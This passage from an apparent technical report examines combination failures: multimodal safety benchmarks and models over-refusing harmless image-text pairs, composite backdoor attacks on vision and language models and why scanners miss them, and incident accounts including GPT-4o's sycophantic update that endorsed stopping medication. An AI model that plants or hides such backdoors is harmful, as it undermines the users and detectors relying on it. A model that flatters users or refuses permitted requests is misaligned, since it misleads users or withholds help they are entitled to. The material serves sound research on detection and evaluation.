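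Half the test memes were hateful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The better of two picture-only models scored 52.7%, a text-only model 62.8%, and the best model that used both pictures and text 69.5%. Trained people scored 84.7%.

The text-only model beat chance partly because a tenth of the test memes were hateful in their text or picture alone, nearly always the text. The confounders may also have helped it. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) observes that most hateful memes could be made harmless by replacing the text with a description of the picture. A model could learn that descriptive captions are usually harmless and make no use of the picture.

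Facebook also ran a competition, which drew 3,173 participants according to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020). *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) explains that, for the later test sets, the organisers added confounders that a model called VisualBERT had misclassified. That made those sets especially hard for VisualBERT and probably for similar models, so these models' scores on them aren't comparable with their scores on the earlier sets.

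### Safe inputs with an unsafe joint meaning

Later benchmarks cover danger as well as hate. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, which includes an item about flying kites near power lines. People wrote 167 of the items. To produce another 102, the researchers gave GPT-4o 2,000 ordinary pictures and asked it for questions that seemed safe but could lead to an unsafe answer. GPT-4o wrote 1,019 questions. An automatic check removed those that were unsafe without the picture, and human reviewers rejected most of the rest.

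People judged the answers that 15 models gave to the 167 human-written items. OpenAI's GPT-4V did best, with 53% safe answers, and the median for the other models was 24%. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the judges also recorded whether each answer was useful. GPT-4V often refused without offering helpful advice. But SIUO has no harmless counterparts to its items, so we can't tell whether a model that answers safely recognised the danger or is just cautious.

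Apple's *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as a preprint in October 2025, includes harmless pairs too. It has 8,187 pairs, each with a different real picture. A language model suggested subjects for the pictures, the researchers retrieved matching images, and a model wrote text to go with each one. One of the researchers graded the pictures, and trained annotators, usually three per item, graded the text and the pair. The grades were safe, unsafe and borderline, where borderline content touches on a harmful subject but only to inform or discuss.

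When the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, the models chose the right grade about 90% of the time. When the picture and the text were each safe and only the pair was unsafe, their accuracy was between about 20% and 55%. Guessing at random among the three grades would be right 33% of the time.

The second result comes from few items. Palaskar and colleagues report 126 comparisons between annotators for this kind of pair, which means about 40 items if three people graded each. With 40 items, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points. The drop from 90% is too large to be chance, but chance could explain the differences between models.

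### Audits of the benchmarks in 2026

A model can score well on such a benchmark without combining the picture and the words if either one alone reveals the answer. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found an extreme case in MSSBench, which *SafeRI* (2026) describes as 1,960 requests with pictures, half of them showing scenes where the request is safe. In its chat section, the unsafe pictures tend to be larger. A rule that calls a scene unsafe if the picture's longest side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat this rule, with 88.4%.

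The commercial models may not have been using image size. Barrios and Barrios made a corrected set of 88 matched pairs of scenes on which the size rule is no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on it and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8%, so recent models can recognise most of these situations when asked to label a scene as safe or unsafe. The scores aren't directly comparable with SIUO's, because SIUO's judges assessed models' ordinary answers to users.

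Zhang and colleagues audited five benchmarks and found that the picture alone helped predict the right label in all of them. They then matched each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request, so that the picture could not help, but now the request alone predicted the label. A simple classifier that saw a blank grey image instead of the photograph ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 96% of the time. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses HoliSafe because it covers five combinations of safe and unsafe parts, including two safe parts with an unsafe joint meaning. HoliSafe has a similar weakness, since Barrios and Barrios found that models given only the request ranked its cases about as well as models that also saw the picture.

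To remove both kinds of clue, Zhang and colleagues built 600 groups of four cases like the dish example. Each group combines a safe scene and a hazardous scene with a request to describe and a request to act. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the scene or only the request can rank the unsafe case first in at most half the groups.

### Unclear labels, weak reasoning or too few examples?

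Some of the models' "errors" may be matters of opinion, especially on hate speech, where people disagree about the right answer. Kiela and colleagues call the agreement between their annotators moderate, and trained people differed from the official label on 15% of the test memes. SIUO's developers report disagreement on only 1.8% of questions, but their two reviewers had seen a warning that explained the danger and only had to pick the safer of two answers. That figure doesn't show how many people would have noticed the danger unprompted.

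Unclear labels can't explain much of the drop in accuracy in VLSU. The models did far worse on pairs with safe parts and an unsafe joint meaning than on pairs in which everything was unsafe, but two annotators agreed on 83% of the first kind and 79% of the second. Agreement was much lower for some borderline content (61% when both parts and the pair were borderline), so unclear labels probably do affect the overall scores. The human score of 91 out of 100, against 74.6 for the best models, is also inflated, because Palaskar and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote.

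Palaskar and colleagues attribute models' errors on picture-text pairs to weak joint reasoning. They had models grade the safety of the picture alone, the text alone and the pair. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had graded both parts correctly. These errors cover every kind of pair, including harmless pairs that a model labeled unsafe.

In the other 66% of errors, the model had misjudged at least one part. Six models have published scores on each part. If their mistakes on pictures and text were independent, they would judge both parts correctly on 39% to 58% of items. If errors on pairs were unrelated to errors on the parts, the models should have judged both parts correctly in about the same share of the pairs they got wrong. The actual share is only 34%, which suggests that misjudging a part causes some of the errors on pairs.

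If the models could reason about a picture and its text together but usually didn't, better instructions should help. Palaskar and colleagues prompted five models to describe the picture, summarise the text, consider how the two work together and only then give a grade. GPT-4o's score rose from 45.8 to 54.4, and a small Qwen model gained about as much. The three models that had started with higher scores barely changed.

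Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers two small models compute partway through processing a picture and a request. It ranked the unsafe case first in 96% of the groups of four for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93% for SmolVLM2, so the necessary information was present. But a classifier given the separately processed picture and request reached 93% and 86%. That fits the dish example, where adding points for each part is enough. So the result doesn't show that the models had combined the two, and it isn't evidence about memes like the skunk and the tumbleweed. Just before the models began to answer, the classifier's success fell to 83% and 56%, so the information had become harder to extract.

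Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, give better evidence that models do combine the parts. They copied internal states between safe and unsafe versions of a pair that differed by a single edit. In all three models, copying the states for the edited part changed the verdict when done in earlier layers, and copying the state at the end of the input changed it when done in later layers. The models apparently use information from the edited part to reach a verdict, though the verdict may be wrong.

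The third explanation is that models see too few examples of such pairs in training. SIUO got only 102 usable questions from 2,000 ordinary pictures, so these pairs may be scarce in training data too. SIUO also notes that many open models had safety training only for text. Zhang and colleagues' classifier gives this explanation some support, because training on suitable examples was enough to make use of information the model already had. But when they trained similar classifiers on one public benchmark and tested them on another, the results were often close to chance. The direct test would be to retrain a model with more of these pairs while keeping everything else the same, and none of these studies did that.

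### Refusing harmless pairs

A model can also mistake a harmless pair for a dangerous one. Palaskar and colleagues cite a chemistry textbook picture paired with the question "What could we create with these mixtures?", which a model should answer helpfully. They found that models tended to misjudge safe and borderline pairs when one part looked unsafe by itself.

Benchmarks made up only of unsafe pairs reward this mistake. The model GLM-4.1V correctly labelled 99.5% of the pairs in MSTS, an earlier benchmark in which every pair is unsafe. On VLSU, where a third of the pairs are unsafe, its accuracy was 40.8% when classifying pairs as safe or unsafe. Labelling every pair unsafe would score 33% on VLSU, and labelling every pair safe would score 67%.

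Palaskar and colleagues tested whether reducing one error increases the other by giving two models instructions that stressed either avoiding harm or being helpful. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model and instruction | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, avoid harm | 34.7 | 62.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 1.5, be helpful | 4.6 | 10.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, avoid harm | 12.9 | 23.4 | 71.2 |
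| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, be helpful | 22.7 | 30.7 | 57.5 |

With the helpful instruction, Gemini refused almost no safe requests but answered almost half of the unsafe ones, which is the expected trade-off. Qwen got worse in both respects, refusing more safe requests and fewer unsafe ones, so an instruction can do more than make a model stricter or more lenient.

Barrios and Barrios explain when the trade-off is unavoidable. One of their examples is a request for camera settings to photograph moving trains, paired with an image taken either from above a rail yard or from the track itself. A small Qwen model gave the yard version an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the track version 26.9%. It ranked the two correctly but classified both as safe because neither reached 50%. Lowering the threshold to 20% would correct the second label, but it would also wrongly flag a harmless scene that scored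 30%.

They tested 14 small open models, most of which ranked scenes better than they labelled them. For the two that ranked MSSBench's chat scenes best, a better threshold would close 32% to 45% of the gap between ranking and labelling. Most of the rest arose because some safe scenes scored higher than some unsafe ones, and no threshold can separate those.

A model that distinguishes the scenes better can reduce both errors. On the full set of chat scenes, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly labelled 94.3% of safe scenes and 82.5% of unsafe ones, against 84.3% and 79.3% for Muse Spark 1.3. But even a correct label may not help the user. A second small model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, labelled the scene on the track unsafe when asked to assess it. When asked only about camera settings, it recommended a fast shutter speed and didn't mention the track.

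## Backdoors triggered by a combination of ordinary features

An attacker who controls a network's training can teach it to label a photograph containing both an aeroplane and a car as "bird", even though the two objects have no special meaning together. The network still recognises aeroplanes and cars separately. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, planted backdoors of this kind in networks for seven tasks.

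Most backdoors, like the watermarks described earlier, respond to a foreign mark such as a small white patch. The mark has nothing to do with the network's job, and the network learns to treat it as overwhelming evidence for one answer. A composite backdoor responds instead to a pairing of things the network already recognises:

| | No car | Car |
|---|---|---|
| **No aeroplane** | usual label | "car" |
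| **Aeroplane** | "aeroplane" | "bird" |

Any aeroplane with any car should trigger the backdoor. Another of the networks, an object detector, reported a traffic light when a person held an umbrella overhead, but not when the umbrella was elsewhere in the picture. A news classifier labelled texts "business" if they moved from sport to world affairs. A face recognition network identified two particular people as a third person when they appeared together, which could defeat an identity check.

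### Results on seven tasks

Lin and colleagues compared each backdoored network with a clean one trained for the same task. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of triggers that worked. The last three give mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and labels objects.

| Task | Ordinary inputs, clean network | Ordinary inputs, backdoored network | Inputs with the trigger |
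|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in small pictures | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Faces | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% |
| News topics | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Object detection, COCO | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.721 |
| Object detection, VOC | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Object detection, ILSVRC | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.536 |

The paper's headline success rate of 76.5% averages the two kinds of score. The four classifiers alone average 85.5%.

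A buyer who tested these networks only on ordinary inputs would have little reason to suspect them. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on the small pictures, which come from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten equally common classes. Even if the whole loss had come from aeroplanes and cars, accuracy on those two classes would have fallen by only 1.5 points. Clean networks rarely gave the attacker's answer when shown the pair, so the altered training must have caused the failure.

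A program made most of the test inputs for the classifiers by joining two examples. To check that the triggers did not depend on this method, Lin and colleagues also edited some face pictures by hand. The trigger worked in 8 of the 9 pictures that showed only the two chosen people, and in 7 of the 9 that also showed someone else. A few new photographs of people under umbrellas also triggered the backdoor in the object detector.

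### Why two scanners missed the backdoors

Neural Cleanse looks for backdoors in a trained network. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign almost any picture to that class. In a clean network, this pattern has to be large, such as a pair of antlers that gets almost any picture classified as a deer. A patch backdoor gives one class a much smaller pattern, which the program flags if its anomaly score exceeds 2.

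The other scanner, ABS, strongly activates the network's individual units, called neurons, one at a time and checks whether the network switches to a particular answer. If it does, ABS reconstructs a possible trigger from that neuron and tests it on clean pictures.

Both methods look for a single strong signal, which a composite backdoor doesn't need. Suppose the scores for "aeroplane" and "car" are each 10 when the object is present and 0 otherwise, and the score for "bird" is their sum minus 5. With one object in the picture, "bird" scores 5, less than that object's 10. With both, "bird" scores 15 and becomes the network's answer. Neither object contributes anything unusual, and no small pattern can replace them. A real network is more complicated, but Lin and colleagues likewise found that the smallest pattern producing the attacker's answer was about as large as in a clean network, and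 that adding the trigger raised the neurons' activity much less than a patch did.

Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored CIFAR-10 network a score of 1.26 and the clean network 1.37. For traffic signs, the backdoored network scored 1.60 and the clean one 1.57. The trigger that ABS reconstructed from the backdoored CIFAR-10 network worked on 22% of clean pictures, compared with 24% for the trigger from the clean network. Triggers reconstructed from networks with patch backdoors typically work on over 90%.

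Lin and colleagues say that neither scanner detected any of the backdoors, but they didn't run both scanners on all seven tasks. Neural Cleanse finished on two tasks and ran out of time on face recognition after four days of checking 1,283 people one by one. The available version of ABS worked only on CIFAR-10. The tests therefore don't show whether a scanner could find the backdoors in the news classifier or the object detectors.

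ABS detected one version of the CIFAR-10 backdoor, in which the network had learned to respond to the visible seam where two pictures met. The trigger that ABS reconstructed worked on every picture. The seam was a single strong feature, so this result fits the explanation that ABS missed the other version because its trigger was a combination of features.

Lin and colleagues compare the planted rule to "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The network gives its usual answer when one object is present and a different answer when both are. But addition was enough to produce this behaviour in the example with scores, as it was for the spoiled dish. We can't tell from the success rates alone whether the real networks added the features' effects or combined them in some other way.

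### Finding the pair from outside or inside

Lin and colleagues also tried a form of pairwise testing. They joined pictures from two classes and checked whether the network unexpectedly assigned the results to the same third class. This distinguished six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks from four clean ones. But the tester had to join the pictures in much the same way as the attacker, and results were weak when the methods didn't match. Testing the face network took too long because its 1,283 people form 822,403 pairs, and the method would miss a trigger that needs three people.

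Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, looked inside the network instead. A picture of an aeroplane and a car may get the label "bird", but the activity it produces in the network need not resemble the activity produced by real birds. Their program, Beatrix, measures the difference in four steps:

1. It takes the output of one layer, which consists of many channels that respond to different visual patterns.
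2. For every pair of channels, it multiplies their activity at each position in the picture and adds the products. The results form a table called a Gram matrix, in which a large entry means that two channels were strongly active in the same places. Beatrix also repeats this with higher powers of the activity, which emphasise the strongest responses.
3. From a few trusted pictures of each class, it learns the normal range of every entry.
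4. It scores each new picture by how far its entries fall outside the ranges for the label the network gave it.

The normal range is the median plus or minus ten times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median. If an entry has a median of 10 and a median absolute deviation of 0.5, its range is 5 to 15. A value of 24 is 9 above the upper limit, so it contributes 9/15 = 0.6. Values within the range contribute nothing. Beatrix averages these contributions over all entries.

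Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on the aeroplane-and-car backdoor in CIFAR-10. Beatrix flagged only one of the ten labels, "bird", as compromised. It detected 92% of the pictures with the trigger and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones.

Beatrix needs access to the network's internal activity and a small set of trusted pictures, 30 per class in most of the experiments. It can detect a backdoor only when a picture containing the trigger arrives, so it can't show before use that a network is safe. It could also raise many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 pictures labelled "bird" contained the trigger, Beatrix would catch about 92 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

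The comparison also lacks a useful control. Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures show one object, so half an aeroplane joined to half a car is unusual even for a clean network, and Beatrix may have flagged the pictures partly for that reason. Testing it on joined pictures that don't trigger the backdoor, such as a cat with a ship, would show how much the unusual format contributed.

An attacker who knows about Beatrix can try to train the network to hide the difference. Ma and colleagues tested this with another type of backdoor, whose trigger varies from picture to picture. At the same false alarm rate, detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 98% with weak hiding to 83% with moderate hiding and 41% with strong hiding. Strong hiding also reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 93% to 70%, which a buyer would probably notice, but moderate hiding reduced it only to 90%.

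### Several words that must all appear

In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors that depend on several common words in different parts of a prompt, such as one in the instruction and another in the text it applies to. In a test on classifying emotions, a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters gave the attacker's answer every time both words were in place.

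When a trigger word was missing or in the wrong part of the prompt, the poisoned model gave the attacker's answer at most 2.1% of the time. The unpoisoned model gave it on 2.2% to 3.0% of these prompts, so an incomplete trigger had no visible effect. Each word stays inactive by itself because the training data also pairs incomplete triggers with normal answers, which teaches the model that no single word predicts the attacker's answer. In one case where the model learned this poorly, a single word set off the backdoor in a third of prompts. Testing words one at a time might reveal such a backdoor but would miss the well-trained one.

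Research on a simpler trigger suggests how a model can combine several words into one signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that learned during training to switch from English to French in response to a harmless Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or pieces of words). The model combines the tokens in the first 10% to 20% of its layers. Through most of the remaining layers, a simple classifier trained to identify the language from the model's internal activity still classifies it as English. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that this kind of trigger relies on many of the components that the model normally uses to handle language. An inspector looking for separate backdoor machinery might therefore find little. However, a fixed phrase is easier to recognise than scattered common words, so the models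 in Huang's tests may work differently.

Huang and colleagues tried three existing defences, and none worked well. ONION removes words that make a text less fluent. It removed none of the trigger words in the instructions and 12% of those in the accompanying text, because common words barely affect fluency. IMBERT removes words that receive unusual attention in the model, but the backdoor still worked more than 95% of the time. For models that also accept images, Huang and colleagues adapted STRIP, which overlays other images on the input and checks whether the answer stays the same. It caught fewer than 30% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 10%.

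### Newer detectors and the access they need

Many people adapt a language model by downloading an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. Even if the model is trustworthy, a stranger's adapter may contain a backdoor. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) presents a program that checks each prompt by monitoring the adapter's internal activity.

An adapter connects to the model at many points. LoRAScan first runs 40 ordinary prompts and picks the 5% of these points where activity varies least, because a disturbance is easiest to see there. It then looks for activity that is both strong and concentrated on a few tokens. If M is the highest activity at a point and A is the average over the prompt, the score is

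M × log(1 + M/A)

With M = 10 and A = 2, the score is about 17.9. If A rises to 8 because the whole prompt produces strong activity, the score falls to about 8.1. LoRAScan compares each score with the scores for ordinary prompts at the same point, averages the results and rejects the prompt if the average is unusually high. It rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts when it used the steadiest 5% of points, 81% when it used all of them and 55% when it used a random 5%.

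The test covered 75 adapters with five kinds of backdoor, one of which was composite. The table compares LoRAScan with three other detectors over all five kinds.

| Detector | What it examines | Triggered prompts rejected | Ordinary prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | The adapter's internal activity | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| ONION | The text of the prompt | 72.1% | 94.4% |
| ConfGuard | The model's confidence in each word it writes | 46.6% | 60.7% |
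| BEAT | Whether the prompt changes how the model refuses a harmful request | 14.4% | 93.4% |

Obidov and Guo don't report separate results for composite triggers, but their totals give a minimum detection rate on them for LoRAScan. A fifth of the 12,475 triggered prompts, or 2,495, had composite triggers, and LoRAScan missed 188 triggered prompts in all. If all 188 had composite triggers, it still rejected 92% of the composite-trigger prompts. The totals give no useful minimum for ONION, which missed about 3,480 prompts and so could have missed every composite trigger and still scored 72% overall.

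LoRAScan needs no examples of the trigger, but it needs access to the adapter's internal activity. People who download the adapter and companies that run the model for others have this access, while customers who can only send prompts and read answers don't. BEAT can work with only prompts and answers, but it did badly in this test. Obidov and Guo acknowledge that an attacker might also train an adapter to smooth out the spikes that LoRAScan looks for.

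Someone who controls the training can look for poisoned examples and remove them before training the final network. *CBPF* (Xia, Hong and Wang, 2024) does this with a composite backdoor of its own. It adds a harmless trigger to every training picture and teaches a temporary network to give one answer to pictures with only that trigger and another to pictures that also contain the attacker's trigger. It then removes the pictures that get the second answer. The method filtered out 99.9% of the poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10, averaged over six attacks. All six used conventional triggers, so it is unknown whether the method would find an attacker's composite trigger.

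### Planted and accidental combinations

A network could also learn a rule like the umbrella backdoor without an attacker. Suppose most of the training photographs of people under umbrellas were taken at city crossings with traffic lights. The network might learn to report a traffic light in any picture of a person under an umbrella, even one taken on a beach. The errors alone wouldn't show whether someone had planted the rule. An investigator would have to examine the training data, or retrain the network without the suspect pictures and check whether the errors disappeared.

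Planted backdoors show that a network can fail on a combination of features while its accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes. CIFAR-10 has no pictures of an aeroplane with a car, so ordinary training doesn't determine how the network will classify one, and an attacker can set the answer by adding training examples. The accidental failures on roads that were both foggy and blurred came from the same gap in training.

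Backdoors are also useful for testing detectors because the researchers know which combination causes the failure, whereas they usually don't know how many accidental failures a network has. However, a detector that finds planted combinations may not find accidental ones. An attacker trains the network on many consistent examples, so the trigger usually works and always leads to the same answer. The accidental failures in M3-Test were much rarer and had no common wrong answer. They may not produce the unusual activity that Beatrix and LoRAScan detect, and neither program's published tests include such failures.

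Lin and colleagues chose their combinations and trained the networks to fail on them, so an 80% success rate measures how well that training worked, not how often backdoors arise by accident. To estimate the accidental rate, researchers would have to test many combinations on networks that nobody has tampered with.

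## Updates that looked sound separately and failed in service

Every product update creates new combinations, because it merges changes that different people made and tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare have each published an account of updates that went wrong in 2025 or 2026. All three mention several changes or conditions, but only Cloudflare explains step by step how they combined.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

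On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised nearly everything they wrote. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists reported conversations, including one in which the model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts.

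OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company prepares such updates. Engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, merge them into one model and evaluate that model before launch. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward correctness or safety, and others reward answers that users like. When different answers score highest on different signals, the weights given to the signals determine which answer scores higher overall.

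The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 1.0 point above a flattering one. The thumbs signal shifts the gap by 0.6 points in favour of the flattering answer, and another change shifts it by the same amount. Either change alone leaves the frank answer 0.4 ahead, so training still favours it, but both together put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead. This would be an additive failure, and OpenAI's remark that the changes may have helped in "tipping the scales" suggests something similar. But the company published no measurements that would distinguish an additive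 failure from an interaction one.

The merged model generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. None of its deployment tests measured sycophancy.

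User approval is a poor substitute for such a test, because people may approve of flattery. Some users objected when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because its replacement seemed cold (Fortune, 2026). Approval also influenced which model OpenAI released. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes and tried the best few on users. The winner, known internally as HH, was the version users preferred and came back to most often. Choosing it this way could have favoured a flattering version even if the training had not.

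### Was each change harmless by itself?

OpenAI wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually". But it had no deployment test for sycophancy, so it had not shown that any of them was harmless in that respect. Its explanation that the changes combined to cause the flattery was, by its own description, an early assessment. It published no ablations, which would have removed one change at a time to see whether the flattery decreased.

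Other accounts place more emphasis on a single cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. If that alone made the model flatter people, the failure came from one faulty change rather than a combination. Another possible cause is the system message launched with the update, which had unintended effects, according to an OpenAI model designer quoted by Georgetown Law. A system message is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's conversation, so it can change a model's behaviour without retraining.

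Accounts also differ on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel before launch to discuss the problem. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review.

To settle the question, OpenAI would need to train the previous version with each change separately and score all the resulting models for sycophancy. The previous version might also be too sycophantic. OpenAI changed the system message on the Sunday after launch and on the Monday began a full rollback to that version, which dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and these included the March version. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to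 lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI later began scoring sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These results are strong evidence that training can lower the measured rate, but weaker evidence about any flattery that the scoring misses, because the reward would not have penalized it.

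### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. In March and April 2026, users complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the assistant less intelligent |
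| Old reasoning cleared when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to a session | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Less text | Coding quality fell |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) describes the three changes as overlapping. By Anthropic's dates, though, only the first two overlapped, so the three never acted together. Anthropic fixed the second six days before it introduced the third. Their effects looked like one broad, inconsistent decline because each change affected different users at different times.

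In the first problem, Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the models slightly less intelligent and much faster, but the company misjudged which of these its users cared about. The change to medium effort was enough by itself to reduce quality.

The second problem was a bug in how Claude Code handled the record of the model's reasoning, which it normally keeps so that the model can use it on later turns. Anthropic meant to delete most of that record once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, the program kept deleting it with every request for the rest of the session. The model had less and less information about why it had made earlier edits, so it became forgetful and repetitive. A tester who left a session idle for more than an hour and then sent one message would have seen the intended behaviour, because the fault began on the next turn. Human and automated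 code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test.

Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. This was the opposite of a joint failure, because the bug was harmful by itself and the added feature hid it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

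Between 26 March and 7 April, some users had both the lower effort setting and the bug. Anthropic doesn't report whether their combined effect was worse than the sum of their separate effects. InfoQ mentions an independent audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had shifted from studying code first towards editing it sooner. Either the setting or the bug could have contributed to that shift, so the audit supports the users' complaints but doesn't separate the causes.

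### The length instruction

Anthropic attributes only the third problem to a combination. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal tests, and Anthropic released it alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Engineers investigating the complaints then removed lines from the system message one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

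In its summary, Anthropic says that the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the system message. Its detailed account blames the one line. The published results can't settle which is right:

| | Without the other changes | With the other changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the length instruction** | not published | higher result |
| **With the length instruction** | not published | 3% lower |

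If the drop in the left-hand column were also 3%, the instruction would be harmful by itself. If there were no drop there, the harm would depend on the other changes. Anthropic had good reason to remove the instruction in either case, so it could fix the problem without the missing results.

The 3% drop came from one of several evaluations, so it could be a false alarm, but the same drop in two models makes chance less likely. Small drops are hard to detect. Suppose a model completes 80% of programming tasks and a change lowers this to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 2,900 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions were given the same tasks. A test also has to include the kind of work that suffers, and Anthropic found the drop only after broadening its evaluations.

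### A permission change that stopped web traffic

Cloudflare's servers stand between many websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and passing on ordinary requests. On 18 November 2025 they began returning error pages instead. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure through five steps:

1. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automated program, called a bot. The model examines about 60 traits of the request, which engineers call its features. A file listing these traits goes out to all the servers every few minutes.
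2. A database query produces the list by asking for the columns of a table with a certain name. The query doesn't specify which database the table belongs to. This had caused no trouble, because the query returned results from only one database.
3. At 11:05, engineers changed the database permissions so that users could also see details of the underlying tables in a second database. The query now returned columns from both, and the file filled with duplicates.
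4. To save time and memory, the traffic software reserved space for at most 200 traits. The new file exceeded that limit, which produced an error.
5. The programmers had not told the software what to do about such an error, so it crashed, and visitors received error pages.

The outage needed four conditions: the new permissions, the unfiltered query, the fixed limit and the unhandled error. If any one had been different, traffic would probably have kept flowing. With a higher limit, for example, the duplicates might have spoiled the model's estimates, but the file would have fitted. In a fault tree, the four conditions would form a minimal cut set. A test of the permissions would have shown that users saw the right tables, and the traffic software would have passed a test with an ordinary file.

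The query failed for much the same reason as the telephone service that checked only the dialled number. The table's name was enough to identify the right table until another change made the name ambiguous.

It remains unexplained how the file reached the limit of 200 traits. Prince writes that the change more than doubled the rows, but the file usually held 60 traits and would have needed more than three times that number to reach the limit.

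The failure was also hard to diagnose. Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually across a group of database servers. Every five minutes the query ran on one part of the group, and it produced a bad file only if that part already had the new permissions. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, hosted by another company, happened to go down at the same time. Engineers replaced the file with an older one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

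An older version of the traffic software gave every request a bot score of zero instead of returning error pages, so customers whose websites blocked suspected bots turned away real visitors.

### A second outage with natural controls

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, and this time the older software crashed. While increasing how much of each request the system could inspect, engineers found that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They turned the tool off with an emergency switch. The tool worked through a rule that runs another set of rules, and nobody had used the switch on that kind of rule before. Using it here exposed an error that had been in the code for many years, according to Cloudflare (2025).

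The outage affected only customers who used both the older traffic software and a standard set of Cloudflare's security rules:

| After engineers used the switch | Newer software | Older software |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the standard rules** | traffic flows | traffic flows |
| **With the standard rules** | traffic flows | error pages |

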